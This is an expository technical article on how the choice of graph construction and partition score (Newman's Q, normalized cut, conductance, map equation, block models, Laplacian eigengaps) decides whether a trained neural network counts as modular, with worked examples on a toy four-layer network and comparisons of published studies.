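# How graph construction and choice of score decide whether a trained neural network counts as modular

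## What it means to call a trained network modular

A system is modular if it can be divided into relatively independent parts. Engineers build modular systems on purpose, and *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) lists the usual reasons: people can work on the parts separately, faults are easier to locate, and the system can grow without a redesign. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Some designers assemble such networks from separate modules, but most networks are not built this way. In a typical image classifier, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and training adjusts all of them together.

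A neural network may develop modules during training, and researchers look for them mostly with graph theory. They turn the network into a graph, divide the graph into groups, score the division and compare the score with a baseline. Researchers can reasonably make these choices differently, and whether the same network counts as modular can depend on which choices they make.

### From network to graph

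A neuron in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*. The result is the neuron's activation:

a_j = f( Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j )

Here w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and b_j is the bias of neuron j. Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes its input only from the layer before it, starting with an input layer that holds the data (such as the pixels of a picture) and ending with an output layer that holds the answer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A description of the network built from activations therefore depends on the inputs used, while one built from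 weights does not.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. Each edge can have a number, the edge weight, that gives the strength of the connection. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry A_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or zero if they have no edge. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats every neuron of an MLP as a node, joins neurons in adjacent layers, and sets each edge weight to the absolute value of the learned weight between the two neurons. A graph built this way is called a weight graph.

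Converting a network to a weight graph discards the biases and the signs of the weights. The direction of the connections is usually lost too. Signals in a network run one way, but most researchers treat the graph as undirected for simplicity and tractability, as Amer and Maul explain. Losing the signs can matter a good deal. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and a third receives one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. Their effects on the third neuron cancel, but the graph still has two edges of weight 1.

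The scores in later sections use three more terms. The degree of a node is the sum of its edge weights, d_i = Σ_j A_ij. The volume of a group X is the sum of its nodes' degrees, vol(X) = Σ_{i in X} d_i. A partition divides all the nodes into non-overlapping groups.

### A running example

A toy network makes the definitions concrete. It has four layers of four neurons, and each neuron connects to all four neurons in the next layer. In each layer, two neurons belong to a left column and two to a right column. Connections within a column have weight 1, and connections between columns have weight *e*, a number from 0 to 1. The columns are two separate networks when e = 0, but when e = 1 all connections are equally strong, so the weights no longer distinguish the columns.

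Each pair of adjacent layers has 4 × 4 = 16 edges between them, and there are three such pairs, so the graph has 48 edges, 24 of weight 1 and 24 of weight *e*. A neuron in the first or last layer has two edges of each weight, so its degree is 2 + 2*e*. A neuron in a middle layer has edges on both sides, so its degree is twice that, 4 + 4*e*. With *e* = 0.1, the degrees are 2.2 and 4.4.

Two partitions of this graph will recur. The column partition separates the left column from the right. The depth partition separates the first two layers from the last two. Each group, in either partition, contains four neurons from the outer layers and four from the middle ones, so its volume is

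4 × (2 + 2e) + 4 × (4 + 4e) = 24 + 24e,

or 26.4 when e = 0.1. Since all the volumes are equal, they cannot account for any difference in score between columns and depth. Only the placement of the edges can.

### Structure and function

A network is structurally modular if it has groups of units with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections to the rest. These groups can be identified from the weights without knowing what each one computes. Functional modularity requires that each group do a distinct part of the task. Biologists often combine the two in one definition. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) describes modular biological systems as separable into nearly independent structural subsystems, each with a specific function. For a trained network, structural and functional modularity need separate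 evidence.

An experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, gives an idea of how much the two can differ. They bred small networks by simulated evolution, in which a computer randomly changes a population of networks and copies the better ones more often. In the main task, the retina problem, a network receives eight black-or-white pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and must report whether both sides show target patterns. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019) reused the task in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*. They count 16 possible patterns per side, 8 of which are targets, so the correct answer is yes for 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible images. The task divides naturally in two, because a network can judge each side separately and then combine the answers.

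Clune and colleagues ran 50 evolutionary trials that selected networks for performance alone, and 50 that also selected for less wiring, measured as the summed squared length of all connections. They scored the best network from each trial with Newman's Q, a measure of structural modularity on which higher is more modular. The median Q was 0.42 in the trials that also selected for less wiring and 0.18 in those that selected for performance alone.

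They then tested function by splitting each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and checking whether the left and right pixels fell into different groups. The pixels did so in 56 per cent of the trials with a wiring cost and in none of the others. They also searched for pairs of neurons whose outputs answered the left and right sub-problems perfectly, and found them in 39 per cent of the wiring-cost trials and in none of the others. The second test is better evidence about function because it uses what neurons compute, while the first uses the wiring and prior knowledge about the task. The wiring-cost trials produced the more modular networks by both tests, as they did by Q, but 44 per cent of those networks failed even the first, easier test.

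Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no natural halves, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The answer depends on all eight inputs. The wiring cost raised Q here too, though less than on the retina problem. A wiring cost can therefore raise the structural score even when the task has no left and right halves for the groups to match.

Experimenters know the sub-tasks of the retina problem in advance, but nobody knows those of an ordinary image classifier. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues study functional modularity in such networks as local specialization, meaning that parts of the network perform comprehensible sub-tasks that contribute to the whole. In their idealized case, every sub-task is necessary for good performance, and a single group of neurons carries it out and does nothing else.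 A person would have to judge whether a sub-task is comprehensible, which is slow, so they measure two stand-ins: importance, the loss in performance when they remove a group, and coherence, the degree to which a group's neurons respond to the same features of the input.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have reasons to want both structural and functional modularity. Filan and colleagues argue that an analyst can understand a modular system by inspecting its modules one by one and then combining the results. Strictly, this requires functional modularity, because finding a tightly wired group explains very little if the group has no describable job. Structural modularity is easy to measure, because an analyst can build a weight graph without running the network on any data. If structural groups tend to be functional ones too, a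 program can pick out candidate groups automatically and researchers can limit the laborious work of interpretation to those, which is the use that Hod and colleagues have in mind. Sparse connections to the outside would also help the analyst directly, by limiting how much of the remaining network she has to consider while studying one group.

### The choices behind a verdict

A claim that a network is modular depends on a series of choices, starting with what to treat as a node. In an MLP, neurons are the obvious choice. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so analysts usually treat each filter's whole output, called a channel, as one node. They must also decide which layers to include. Filan and colleagues included the input pixels and the outputs as nodes in MLPs, but in convolutional networks they left out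 the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

The analyst must also choose the edges. A weight graph uses the learned weights alone. An activation-weighted graph combines each weight with how active the sending neuron is on data. A correlation graph joins two neurons according to how similarly they respond across inputs, whether or not any weight connects them. This choice can determine what kind of module an analyst can find. For example, four neurons in the same layer that all respond to the same feature form a tight cluster in a correlation graph, but they have no edges among themselves in a weight graph of an MLP, because its connections run only between layers. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which its authors have since replaced with the studies by Filan and Hod and their colleagues, makes the same point about whole layers. A designer can configure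 each layer separately, so layers are modular in an engineering sense, but they fail the network-science definition because they have no internal connections.

Given a graph, the analyst picks a score and searches for the partition that does best on it. Checking every partition is feasible only for very small networks. The sixteen neurons of the running example can be split into two non-empty groups in 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 ways, which a computer can check in moments. The MLPs in the main experiments of Filan and colleagues have 1,024 neurons in their hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and these neurons alone allow 2^1023 − 1 two-way splits, a number with 308 digits. Practical search methods are therefore approximate, so a poor score can mean either that the network lacks groups or that the search missed them.

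The score also needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues point out that any unevenness in the weights can make a graph easier to divide, so they compare a trained network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. The last decision is whether and how to check the groups against their functions in the network. Three of the studies above made these decisions as follows.

| Decision | Clune and colleagues | Filan and colleagues | Hod and colleagues |
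|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Neurons with at least one connection | Neurons or channels | Neurons or channels |
| Edges | Connections in the evolved network | Size of the learned weights | Size of the weights, or squared rank correlations between activations |
| Score | Newman's Q | Normalized cut | Importance and coherence of each group |
| Search | Approximate maximization of Q | Spectral clustering into 12 groups | Spectral clustering into 16 or 32 groups |
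| Baseline | Networks evolved without a wiring cost | Untrained networks and shuffled copies | Random groups of the same size in the same layer |
| Function | Separation of left and right inputs; neurons that solve one half | Indirect, through tasks suited to parallel processing | Removal of groups; images that excite a group's neurons |

(Spectral clustering finds groups using a matrix's eigenvectors.) No two columns match in every row. All three studies report some form of modularity, but their baselines test different things: whether a wiring cost makes a difference, whether training arranges weights in a special way, and whether the groups are better than random groups of neurons.

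### Where the two scores came from

The table's two structural scores come from different fields. Newman's Q, which grew out of the study of social and biological networks, is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected if the edges fell at random while every node kept its degree. In 2004 the physicists Newman and Girvan proposed a measure of how strongly a network divides into communities in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, partly to decide how many communities to report. They distinguished this problem from graph partitioning, an older problem in computer science whose standard example is allocating computing jobs to processors. An engineer allocating jobs knows the number of processors, wants a balanced load, and needs to divide the jobs even if they form no natural groups. A scientist studying friendships or metabolism doesn't know the number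 of groups or their sizes.

Two years later, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman explained why counting the edges between groups is not enough. With no restriction on group sizes, putting every node into one group minimizes that count, because no edges then run between groups. A good division has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce, so the measure has to include that expected number. Newman tested his method on friendships in a university karate club that later split after a dispute, and the computed division matched the two factions exactly.

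Biologists took up Q to study why evolution produces modular organisms. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that simulated evolution usually produced non-modular networks when the goal was fixed, but modular ones when the goal kept changing and always combined the same sub-goals. Clune and colleagues later found that adding a wiring cost produced modular networks even when the goal stayed fixed. By 2019 Ellefsen and colleagues were using Q as a target for evolution as well as to measure the networks it produced.

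The normalized cut, or n-cut, divides the weight leaving each group by the group's volume and sums the results, so a lower score means a more modular network. Filan and colleagues credit it to Shi and Malik, who published it in 2000 as a method for image segmentation, which is dividing a picture into coherent regions. Filan and colleagues also prune their MLPs, which means deleting most of the small weights. They take their motive from the evolutionary studies, citing Clune and colleagues for the idea that pressure to use fewer connections may cause modularity.

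"Modular" has no fully settled meaning in this literature. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, and notes in a footnote that it does not mean Q, the technical measure of modularity in network science. That paper calls a network modular when its n-cut is low, while the evolutionary literature does so when its Q is high. The methods behind the two senses also differ. Spectral clustering, as Filan and colleagues run it, divides a network into however many groups the analyst asked for, whether or not the network has them, whereas Newman's procedure can leave the network undivided.

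## Newman's Q, normalized cut and other partition scores

Newman's Q and the normalized cut combine the same quantities and differ only in how much each group counts. Let T be the sum of all degrees in the graph, which is twice the total edge weight because each edge counts towards the degrees of two nodes. A group X has a volume share, s_X = vol(X)/T, and a leaving rate, ℓ_X, which is the weight of the edges leaving X divided by vol(X).

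### Newman's Q

The formula for Q adds up, over all pairs of nodes in the same group, the difference between the actual and the expected weight:

Q = (1/T) Σ (A_ij − d_i d_j / T), for all i and j in the same group.

Analysts call the rule for the expected weight, d_i d_j / T, a null model. It comes from cutting every edge in the middle, so that each node holds loose ends whose total weight is its degree, and then rejoining the ends at random. An end at node i meets an end at node j with probability d_j / T, and node i holds ends of total weight d_i, so the expected weight between them is d_i d_j / T. The null model gives some expected weight even between neurons in the same layer, where an MLP has none. The factor 1/T turns the sum into a share of the total weight. Newman (2013) points out in *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning* that this factor is purely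 conventional, because it doesn't affect which partition scores best.

Boyd, Bae and colleagues (2017), in *Simplified Energy Landscape for Modularity Using Total Variation*, rewrote Q in terms of cuts and volumes. In the notation above, their result is

Q = 1 − Σ s_X ℓ_X − Σ s_X².

The first sum is the share of edge weight that runs between groups. The second sum is smallest when the groups have equal volume. A partition therefore gets a high Q when it cuts little weight and its groups have similar volumes, and Boyd and colleagues stress that nothing else affects Q.

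Take the column partition of the running example with e = 0.2. Each column has a volume of 24 + 24 × 0.2 = 28.8, so T = 57.6 and each volume share is 0.5. The 24 edges between the columns have a total weight of 4.8, which gives each column a leaving rate of 4.8/28.8 = 0.167. Then

Q = 1 − 0.167 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.333.

For any e, the leaving rate is e/(1 + e) and Q = 1/(1 + e) − 1/2. Q falls from 0.5, when the columns are separate networks, to 0, when all connections are equally strong. No division into k groups can score above 1 − 1/k, because the sum of squared shares is at least 1/k, so the limit for two groups is 0.5.

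### Normalized cut

The normalized cut is the sum of the leaving rates:

n-cut = Σ ℓ_X.

With e = 0.2, the column partition has an n-cut of 0.167 + 0.167 = 0.333, which happens to equal its Q. For any e, its n-cut is 2e/(1 + e), which rises from 0 to 1 as the columns merge.

Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut/k as a probability. If we choose one of the k groups uniformly at random, then choose an edge end attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the edge's weight, n-cut/k is the probability that the edge leads out of the group. In the running example, it is one in six. Q contains a similar probability, Σ s_X ℓ_X, but there we choose the edge end from the whole graph, so groups with larger volumes come up more often.

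Dividing by volume matters because the smallest raw cut into two or more groups often separates one node from all the rest, as Newman noted in 2006. In the running example, separating one first-layer neuron cuts a weight of 2.4, half the 4.8 cut by separating the columns. But the single-neuron split has a much worse n-cut, 2.4/2.4 + 2.4/55.2 = 1.04, because all of the neuron's weight leaves its group. Its Q is slightly negative, at −0.003. Both scores correctly rank the column split as better.

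Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number changes neither score. However, papers define n-cut differently. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses a version that, according to its footnote, differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2. Filan and colleagues use the same formula, so an analyst should check the definition before comparing values across papers.

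### Converting n-cut into Q

If all k groups have the same volume, every share is 1/k. The weight between groups is then Σ ℓ_X / k = n-cut/k, and the squared shares add up to k × (1/k)² = 1/k. Substituting both into the formula for Q gives

Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k.

A Q of zero corresponds to an n-cut of k − 1, which is also the n-cut expected by chance for groups of any size. Under the null model, a group's expected leaving rate is 1 − s_X, and these rates add up to k − 1 across the k groups.

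The formula lets us compare n-cuts across different numbers of groups and with the Q values of the evolutionary studies. In the table below, the n-cuts are published averages or ranges from Filan and colleagues and from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, and the last column is calculated from them. The MLPs were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the last two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Dropout is a training method that switches off neurons at random.

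| Network | Groups | n-cut | Share of weight leaving | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, untrained | 12 | 10.2 to 10.4 | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| MLP, trained, not pruned | 12 | 10.024 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| MLP, pruned | 12 | 8.880 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| MLP, pruned, with dropout | 12 | 8.350 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| MLP, untrained | 4 | 2.3 to 2.45 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| MLP, pruned | 4 | 2.000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
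| MLP, pruned, with dropout | 4 | 1.840 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| MLP, pruned | 2 | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 4.125 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Inception-V3 | 12 | 2.906 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

For the pruned MLP divided into twelve groups, Q is 1 − 1/12 − 8.880/12 = 0.177. Clune and colleagues found about the same median Q, 0.18, in networks evolved for performance alone, and a much higher one, 0.42, in networks evolved with a penalty on wiring. The comparison is rough, since the evolved networks are tiny and the MLPs have more than a thousand hidden neurons. But it helps explain why *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms, even though many of them had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled copies. With four groups, half of the edge weight runs between groups.

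*Identification of Community Structures in Networks Employing a Modified Divisive Algorithm* (2025) attributes to Newman and Girvan the common rule of thumb that real unweighted networks with strong communities have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7. By that rule, the pruned MLPs pass when divided into two groups but fail with four or twelve. Yet two is the only number of groups at which none of the MLPs had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. A fixed threshold for Q is therefore poor evidence of modularity on its own. Boyd and colleagues also caution that maximizing Q finds communities even in random graphs, and that very different partitions of one graph can have nearly equal Q scores.

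The estimates also assume equal volumes, which the published tables do not give. These estimates are probably least reliable for the ImageNet networks, whose layers differ greatly in size. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its architecture, which its designers made modular.

### When the groups have very different volumes

The conversion fails when volumes differ, and the reason is easy to see if each group gets a surplus: the leaving rate expected by chance minus the actual one,

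r_X = (1 − s_X) − ℓ_X.

Q is the volume-weighted average of these surpluses, Σ s_X r_X. Their plain average is (k − 1 − n-cut)/k, the right-hand side of the conversion formula. Q therefore weights each group by its volume, while n-cut weights all groups equally. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) gives another form of this relation, which it credits to Yu and Ding: maximizing Q with each group's term divided by the group's volume is equivalent to minimizing n-cut.

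With only two groups, the scores always agree on whether a partition is better than chance, because

Q = 2 s_1 s_2 (1 − n-cut)

whatever the volumes are. Q is positive exactly when n-cut is below 1. With three or more groups there is no such guarantee. Suppose one isolated group has 2 per cent of the volume, and two groups with 49 per cent each send 95 per cent of their weight to one another. The n-cut is 0 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, slightly better than the chance value of 2, but Q is −0.41.

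The disagreement is most extreme when there are many tiny isolated groups. Take a graph with eleven groups that have 0.1 per cent of the volume each and a giant group with the remaining 98.9 per cent, and no edges between any of them. Every leaving rate is zero, so n-cut is 0, a perfect score. For Q,

Q = 1 − 0 − (11 × 0.001² + 0.989²) = 1 − 0.97813 = 0.022.

The conversion formula would have given 1 − 1/12 = 0.917. Each tiny group has a surplus of 0.999, and n-cut gives that the same weight as the giant group's surplus of 0.011.

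Filan and colleagues ran into this problem with MLPs trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Some of these networks had n-cuts near zero, apparently because the partitions were extremely unbalanced, with small groups of neurons effectively disconnected from the rest. They felt that these scores did not reflect how clusterable most of the network was, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero.

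Their diagnosis is convincing, but retraining means that the published averages for L2 describe only the networks that did not break up in this way, and L2 may itself cause the breakup. Switching to Q would not have fixed the measurement either. Q would have been close to zero for these partitions, but that would not show whether the bulk has modules, because the partition leaves the bulk in one piece. An analyst studying the bulk can remove the detached groups, report how many there were, and cluster what remains. Filan and colleagues already do something similar when they leave out neurons whose weights have all been pruned.

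### Conductance

Conductance rates one group at a time. It is the weight leaving the group divided by the volume of the group or of everything outside it, whichever is smaller:

conductance(X) = (weight leaving X) / min(vol(X), T − vol(X)).

The conductance of a group with at most half of the volume is its leaving rate ℓ_X. Each column of the running example has a conductance of 0.167 when e = 0.2. To score a whole partition, an analyst can report the average or the worst conductance across its groups.

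A group with low conductance is well separated from the rest of the graph, whatever the rest looks like. This makes conductance useful for finding one self-contained part of a network, because a single good group in a large tangled graph barely changes Q. But tiny detached groups also score well on conductance, including all twelve groups in the example above, which have a conductance of zero.

Conductance also differs from Q in that it doesn't subtract an expected value. If the pruned MLP's twelve groups each have less than half of the volume, their average conductance is 0.74, meaning that about three-quarters of their weight leads outside. By that measure they are hardly groups. Q is still positive, because twelve equal groups in a random graph would have 11/12, or 92 per cent, of their weight leading outside. Both descriptions are correct, but conductance is more useful to someone who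 hopes to study a group in isolation, since it measures how much of the group's wiring they would have to ignore.

### The map equation

The map equation scores a partition by how short it can make the description of a random walk on the graph. At each step, the walker follows an edge from its current node, choosing heavier edges more often. The partition allows a two-level code. Each group has short code words for its nodes, which other groups can reuse as towns reuse street names, and one more word for leaving. A separate index has a word for entering each group. If the walker stays inside groups for a long time, the short words save more length than the leaving and entering words add.

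For an undirected graph, the walker visits node i a share d_i/T of the time and leaves group X at the rate q_X = s_X ℓ_X per step. The average number of bits per step is

L = q H(index) + Σ (q_X + s_X) H(X),

where q is the sum of all q_X. H(index) is the entropy of the index, which is the shortest possible average length of its code words given how often each occurs, and H(X) is the same quantity for the words used inside group X. A lower L is better. With everything in one group, no index is necessary and L is simply the entropy of the visits.

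In the running example, the eight neurons in the outer layers each get 1/24 of the visits and the eight in the middle layers 1/12. Without any division,

L = 8 × (1/24) × log₂ 24 + 8 × (1/12) × log₂ 12 = 3.92 bits.

With the column partition and e = 0.2, each group has q_X = 4.8/57.6 = 0.083. The index adds 0.17 bits per step and the two groups' codes add 1.80 bits each, for a total of 3.78 bits. This is 0.14 bits per step shorter than with no division. With e = 0.3 the length rises to 4.01 bits, which is longer than with no division, although Q is still 0.27. The columns shorten the description only when e is below about 0.26, whereas Q remains positive for every e below 1. Q is positive whenever more of the edge weight falls within groups than expected by chance, but the description gets shorter only if the walker stays in each group long enough for the shorter group codes to save more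 bits than the index adds.

A random walk is a questionable model of a neural network. On an undirected graph, the walker can step from a later layer back to an earlier one, while signals in an MLP only go forward. A group in which the walker stays for a long time does not necessarily carry out a computation.

### Description length under a block model

A stochastic block model is a recipe for generating random graphs with groups. In the version that Newman recommends, the number of edges between nodes i and j is random, with an average of d_i d_j ω_rs, where r and s are the groups of the two nodes and ω_rs sets how readily those groups connect. He prefers it to the simpler standard model, which ignores differences in degree and therefore fits most real networks badly. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a graph is

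log P = ½ Σ (A_ij log ω_rs − d_i d_j ω_rs), for all i and j.

Allowing more groups never worsens the best fit, so likelihood alone cannot show whether a division is justified. Description length is the number of bits needed to state the partition and the values of ω, plus the number needed to state the graph once these are known, which is −log₂ P. A division is worthwhile if it saves more bits on the graph than are needed to state the division.

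With the best-fitting values of ω, the saving over an undivided graph is the number of edges times the mutual information between the groups at an edge's two ends. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one end's group reveals about the other's. For the column partition with e = 0.2, five-sixths of the edge weight stays inside a column, and the mutual information is 0.35 bits per edge. Stating which of two columns each of the sixteen neurons belongs to takes 16 bits, plus a few more for ω.

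The total saving at 0.35 bits per edge depends on the number of edges, but the graph has weights instead of an edge count. If a weight of 1 counts as one edge, the total is 28.8 edges and the saving is about 10 bits, less than the 16 needed. If a weight of 0.2 counts as one edge and a weight of 1 as five, the total is 144 edges and the saving is about 50 bits, well over 16. The choice of unit therefore changes the block model's result for the same network, while Q and n-cut both stay at 0.333. A block model intended for edge counts should not be applied directly to learned weights. The analyst needs a version that explicitly models how weights vary.

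Block models also reward patterns other than dense groups. If the running example is divided into its four layers, all the edges run between groups, so Q is −0.28 and n-cut is 4, the worst value possible. But knowing the layer at one end of an edge narrows down the layer at the other end. The mutual information is 1.25 bits per edge, compared with 1 bit for the columns even when they are completely separate. An unrestricted block model can thus rank the layers of an MLP above its columns, which describes the graph accurately but only recovers layers the analyst already knew about.

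Newman avoids this by allowing only two values, a higher ω_in for pairs in the same group and a lower ω_out for pairs in different groups. With two groups, maximizing the likelihood is then almost the same as maximizing Q. The only important difference is that Q's expected weight, d_i d_j / T, is replaced by ν d_i d_j, where ν = (ω_in − ω_out)/(ln ω_in − ln ω_out). In this restricted setting, Q amounts to a block model with ν fixed at 1/T, whereas a statistician would estimate ν from the graph.

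### Scores from Laplacian eigenvalues

All the scores so far need a partition. Eigenvalue scores come from the graph directly, so they do not depend on how well a search algorithm did. The normalized Laplacian is the matrix

L_norm = I − D⁻¹A,

where D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues of L_norm lie between 0 and 2. The number of zeros among them equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph, and an eigenvalue slightly above zero is a sign of pieces that a few weak edges hold together.

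The connection with Q and n-cut comes from a standard approximation. Finding the best two-way split is hard because each node must be fully in one group or the other. Newman replaced this choice with a real number s_i for each node and found that maximizing Q and minimizing n-cut both lead to the same equation, As = λDs. A solution is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 1 − λ. In this approximation the best Q is λ/2 and the best n-cut is 1 − λ, which agrees with the conversion formula for two equal groups. The approximation is exact for the running example with e = 0.2, where s_i is +1 for every left neuron and −1 for every right neuron. A left neuron in the first layer has weight 2 to its own column and 0.4 to the other, so λ = (2 − 0.4)/2.4 = 0.667, and both scores are 0.333.

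Although the two searches share an equation, Q and n-cut can still rank the finished partitions differently. *Modularity bounds for clusters located by leading eigenvectors* (2016) shows that, under certain conditions, the groups obtained from eigenvectors of a degree-normalized version of Q's matrix have positive ordinary Q if the eigenvalues are positive.

An eigenvalue can also be low for reasons largely unrelated to communities. Newman applied his method to a network of US political blogs, which divides clearly into two camps. The eigenvector that should have revealed the camps was concentrated on a few blogs with extremely high degrees, and the camps appeared only in the next eigenvector. A trained network in which a few neurons have most of the weight could mislead an analyst in the same way.

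Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so training can lower them. Filan and colleagues trained small MLPs with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. They relied on the Cheeger inequalities, which use the second eigenvalue to bound a graph's lowest possible conductance from above and below. Over ten networks, the average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 without pruning, with no loss of test accuracy. With pruning, it fell from 7.11 to 5.51, while accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. The unpruned score of 8.93 is less impressive than it looks, because shuffled copies of those networks averaged even lower, at 8.14.

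An eigengap is the difference between consecutive eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian, sorted in increasing order. If a graph has k clear groups, it has k eigenvalues near zero and then a jump, so the position of the largest gap estimates the number of groups, and its size indicates how distinct they are. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) use this score, but they compute it separately for each layer, from a graph of similarities between neurons instead of the weight graph. They take the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, scale them to a vector of length 1, and use the dot product of two neurons' vectors as their similarity. The score can show whether a layer's neurons fall into groups that draw on the same inputs, but not whether groups in successive layers correspond.

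This score is stricter than Q on the running example. Two neurons in the same column have a similarity of 1, and two in different columns have a similarity of 2e/(1 + e²). The four eigenvalues for a layer are 0, 1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))², 1 and 1. With e = 0.1 they are 0, 0.33, 1 and 1, and the largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. With e = 0.2 they are 0, 0.56, 1 and 1, and the largest gap comes after the first, which indicates only one group. The table compares these results with the other scores.

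| e | Q | n-cut | Bits per step saved by columns (map equation) | Groups according to the largest eigengap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.09 | 1 |

Qian and colleagues trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output was a function of a single input. A network can solve this task with four separate channels, in which case each layer should have four eigenvalues near zero. This pattern appeared when they added noise that grew with a neuron's activity, or a penalty that imitates such noise by multiplying each neuron's squared activation by its squared outgoing weights. It did not appear with ordinary training or with noise of constant size. In a variant of the task that first mixed two of the inputs, the eigenvalues indicated three groups in the first layer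 and four in the later ones, a difference that a single score for the whole network would not have shown.

The score became unstable under two other training penalties. Penalizing activations alone produced modular connections, but it also produced dead neurons, which do not respond to any input, and these made the Laplacian numerically unstable. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero, made the connections so sparse that the eigenvalues were again unstable.

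The formulas suggest why. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights to length 1 means dividing by their length, which magnifies the tiny values left in a neuron with almost no incoming weight. In a very sparse layer, a neuron may share no inputs with any other. It then forms a disconnected piece by itself and adds an eigenvalue of exactly zero, as much as a large, well-formed module would add. The same weakness gave Filan and colleagues their near-zero n-cuts, and it arises under the same kinds of training, those that shrink weights or silence neurons. A penalty that produces more dead or detached neurons can therefore appear to produce more modules, so analysts who compare such penalties by eigengap or n-cut should first count these neurons in each network.

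## Building the graph from weights

The first step in building a graph is deciding which parts of the network become nodes, so an analyst can remove some detached neurons before computing any score.

### Choosing the nodes

Filan and colleagues leave out the neurons that lost all their weights in pruning. Such a neuron has degree zero, which would break spectral clustering because the normalized Laplacian divides by each node's degree. But a neuron that keeps a single tiny weight stays in the graph and can distort the n-cut.

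Including the inputs and outputs roughly doubles the number of edges in the graph before pruning. These MLPs have 28 × 28 = 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, or 1,818 possible nodes. Just over half of their 399,872 weights (784 × 256 = 200,704) connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. Leaving out the pixels would focus the score on the hidden layers, but the analyst could no longer see whether different groups of neurons receive input from different parts of the image. Filan and colleagues left out the input layer in convolutional networks, so their scores for MLPs and convolutional networks cover different parts of the network.

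Using channels as nodes also limits which modules an analyst can find. Each channel covers the whole image, so it cannot belong to the left or right half. Filan and colleagues had to work around this when they designed tasks with two separable parts. For MLPs they placed two shrunken images side by side, but for convolutional networks they put the two images in separate input channels.

The choice of nodes is wider in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP neurons, which process each position separately. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) built graphs of several transformers from their weights alone. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 28,512 candidate edges between its 144 heads and about 620 million between its neurons. The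 head graph is much easier to divide and inspect, but each head must go into a single group, even if it does several jobs.

Learned features can also serve as nodes. A transformer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity, so a single neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. Features may be more meaningful nodes than neurons, but the list depends on the data used to train the second network, and combining features reproduces the activations only approximately. Wang notes that features could enter a weight-based graph in the same way as neurons, because they also read and write through fixed matrices, but leaves this to future work.

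### Turning weights into edges

An analyst could reasonably square the learned weights instead of taking their absolute values, which makes strong connections count for more. In the running example with e = 0.2, squaring leaves the connections within columns at 1 and reduces those between columns to 0.04. The column partition's Q rises from 0.33 to 0.46, although the network is the same. The table shows how other rules affect this partition.

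| Rule for the edges (e = 0.2) | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared weight | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Absolute weight, dropping everything below 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 for every non-zero weight | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute weight, plus a skip connection of weight 1 around every layer | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Depending on the rule, the columns get the best score possible for two groups or do no better than chance.

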